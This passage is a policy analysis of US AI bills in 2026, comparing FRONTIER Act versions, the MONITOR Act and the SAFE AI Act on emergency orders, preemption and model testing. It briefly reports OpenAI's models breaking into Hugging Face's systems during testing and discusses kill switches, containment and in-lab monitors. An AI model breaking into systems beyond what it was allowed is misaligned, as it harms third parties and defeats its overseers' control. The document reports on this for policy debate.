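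Most of this work would fall to an under secretary whose job the bill barely describes. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the position. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum rules for safety frameworks, the licensing rules for auditors, and the criteria for deciding when a company has changed a model or framework enough to trigger new duties. The official summary lists no money for the office and none of the draft's special hiring powers. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would have the Commerce Department establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to a June text from the House Science Committee (2026). If Congress passed both bills, it would have to decide how to divide the work between the center and the under secretary.

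### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the July bill, which has no equivalent in the June draft, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, so the two orders together could keep a model off the market for 135 days. The secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. A licensed auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

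These are many of the protections that critics of the June restrictions on Anthropic had wanted. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Commerce could try to get around that last clause by citing the same grounds as in its June letter, export law and foreign military intelligence, and arguing that section 8 did not apply. Anthropic would have a better case in court than it had in June, especially if officials were publicly calling its model a cyber weapon, but it could still lose. The clause would help a company in OpenAI's position even less, because the White House only asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which does not count as a restriction.

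If Anthropic defied an order, it would face fines of up to $10 million a day, or about 5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is ten times the share that an ordinary violation could cost. Willful defiance would also be a crime, which would probably worry executives more than the fines.

### Narrower preemption and a stalled bill

The July bill preempts state law on only three subjects, all of which it regulates itself: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It expressly preserves laws protecting minors, which removes much of the uncertainty over chatbot laws. States could again write their own rules on how developers test their models for racial bias.

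The effect on existing laws in California, New York and Illinois is less clear. The official summary says states could not impose "new substantive obligations", which suggests that old ones would survive. But it also says the clause is "aimed at" statutes like these and names all three. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favors the bill, interprets it as preempting new state laws. The draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but the summary gives no expiry date for the new clause. The sponsors may have replaced broad, temporary preemption with narrow, permanent preemption.

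The narrower version attracted some support, as Bullock had expected. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed it, and the Alliance for a Better Future called it "a serious step forward", according to Capitol Releases.

The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts in its jurisdiction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after that. In August, Subramanyam pushed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he also wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. No markup appears to have taken place.

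In October, Energy and Commerce chairman Brett Guthrie endorsed part of the bill and said he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". The sponsors had cut the bill's preemption a great deal since June. But *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats still considered it unacceptable and that party leaders resented that Trahan had bypassed them.

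Other proposals addressed the same questions that autumn. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop.

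### Trahan's revision

On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor on its own (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

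In December, the same writers' *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed two striking features of the revised bill. The bill would let the government block dangerous models, and it would not override stronger state laws. Both depart greatly from the June draft, but only the second was new in November, because the power to block models through emergency orders dates from July.

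Proposals in California show how much the change could matter. On November 18, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and shut down models in an emergency. The proposals also include independent monitors inside AI laboratories. The June draft would probably have blocked most of these measures for three years, because they concern how companies develop models. The July bill might have blocked the monitors as a form of outside auditing, but probably not the emergency shutdowns, which aren't on its list of forbidden subjects. The revised version would allow California to have both the monitors and the shutdowns.

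Trahan lost her Republican partner, Obernolte, over the revision, at least for now. She has said that she is still talking to him, but he has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues describe another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, as the only bipartisan bill of the three leading ones, so Franklin and Houchin evidently had not joined the revision either. Obernolte remains the lead sponsor of the July version of H.R. 9925, which still contains the preemption clause.

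After Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November elections, Trahan had less reason to offer preemption. The draft had offered companies and Republicans relief from state laws in return for federal safety rules. Her revision keeps the safety rules but drops preemption, which makes it easier for Democrats to support and harder for Obernolte.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

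Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations to examine the models. In his September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued for making them compulsory.

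Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

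The three sponsors would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or companies. Under this rule, a company in Hugging Face's position could sue if OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The June draft left such claims to existing state law.

The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit the speed of AI progress. CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the resources for developing frontier models. It could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Under the June draft, auditors could at most have criticized a company for doing such research without enough control over it.

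Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy makes the same point in terms that may appeal to other Republicans, saying that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards. The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

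### What would happen to the order's voluntary testing?

| Bill | Who examines models | Power over release | Likely effect on voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private auditors | Emergency orders | Continues beside the law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private auditors | Government can block dangerous models | Continues beside the law |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organizations | Approval required before release | Largely replaced |
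| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block dangerous models | Largely replaced, after about 18 months |

Under either version of the FRONTIER Act, agencies could keep the executive order's framework, and a developer could volunteer a model for testing while meeting its legal duties separately. If the NSA found during a 30-day test that a model could shut down power stations, it could tell the secretary of commerce, who might issue an emergency order. Testing has no such consequence under the executive order, so it could feel less voluntary under the Act, and companies might be less willing to take part. The government would still see a model like Alder early only if the developer chose to share it.

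The MONITOR Act would make the order much less useful, because a developer that needed approval anyway would gain little from a separate voluntary review before release. The order's clause on mandatory licensing would not block the Act, since the clause does not bind Congress. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That description fits the handling of GPT-5.6 in June, when officials cleared customers one by one, better than it fits the text of the order.

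The SAFE AI Act would replace early access with something close to permanent access, since the evaluators would already be inside the company. But the order's framework would remain the government's main way to see new models during the 18 months before most of the Act's rules took effect. Neither bill would necessarily end the part of the order that helps companies choose trusted partners. Giving banks and hospitals an early look at a model that finds software flaws would be useful under any of these systems.

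### The White House's position

Coverage of the three leading bills mentions no White House endorsement for any of them. In March, the administration had asked Congress to preempt state AI laws and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. All three bills would instead leave stronger state laws in place and create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

The White House had moved closer to the bills on audits. In October it announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By early December, the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. This was one of the June draft's main requirements, but the draft would have given developers a year after enactment to comply. The administration's version lacked the draft's licensing rules for auditors and its fines. Unless an existing statute gives the force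 power over the companies, the deadline depends on their cooperation, as the testing framework does.

Trump's support would probably matter most for preemption. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in October that no national framework would succeed unless Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took preempting state laws on frontier models seriously. Her proposal calls for "constant oversight" by the government and independent experts and doesn't discuss preemption. Republicans who agree with Thierer have little reason to vote for any of the three bills as they stand.

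### What happens in January 2027?

The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires, including H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it will get a new number and start again in committee. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December, so its sponsors could wait and introduce it in January.

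That left about four weeks to pass a law. In October, Hashim and Irwin had predicted that none of that autumn's AI bills would pass in 2026, although some Democrats feared Republicans would try to push one through before losing their majorities. By late November, Hashim and colleagues still thought the prospects for federal legislation were grim over the next few months, but that Congress could act quickly if it wanted to.

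Democratic control will make hearings more likely for Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act, because the majority party chairs the committees. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. But Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the bills will need many more Republican supporters than Maloy. Even if Trump signed the SAFE AI Act at the end of March 2027, most of its rules would not take effect until the end of September 2028.

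California may act first. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the report's recommendations starting in January, and no federal law yet prevents the state from acting. The executive order does not expire when this Congress ends, so the government can keep testing models that companies volunteer.
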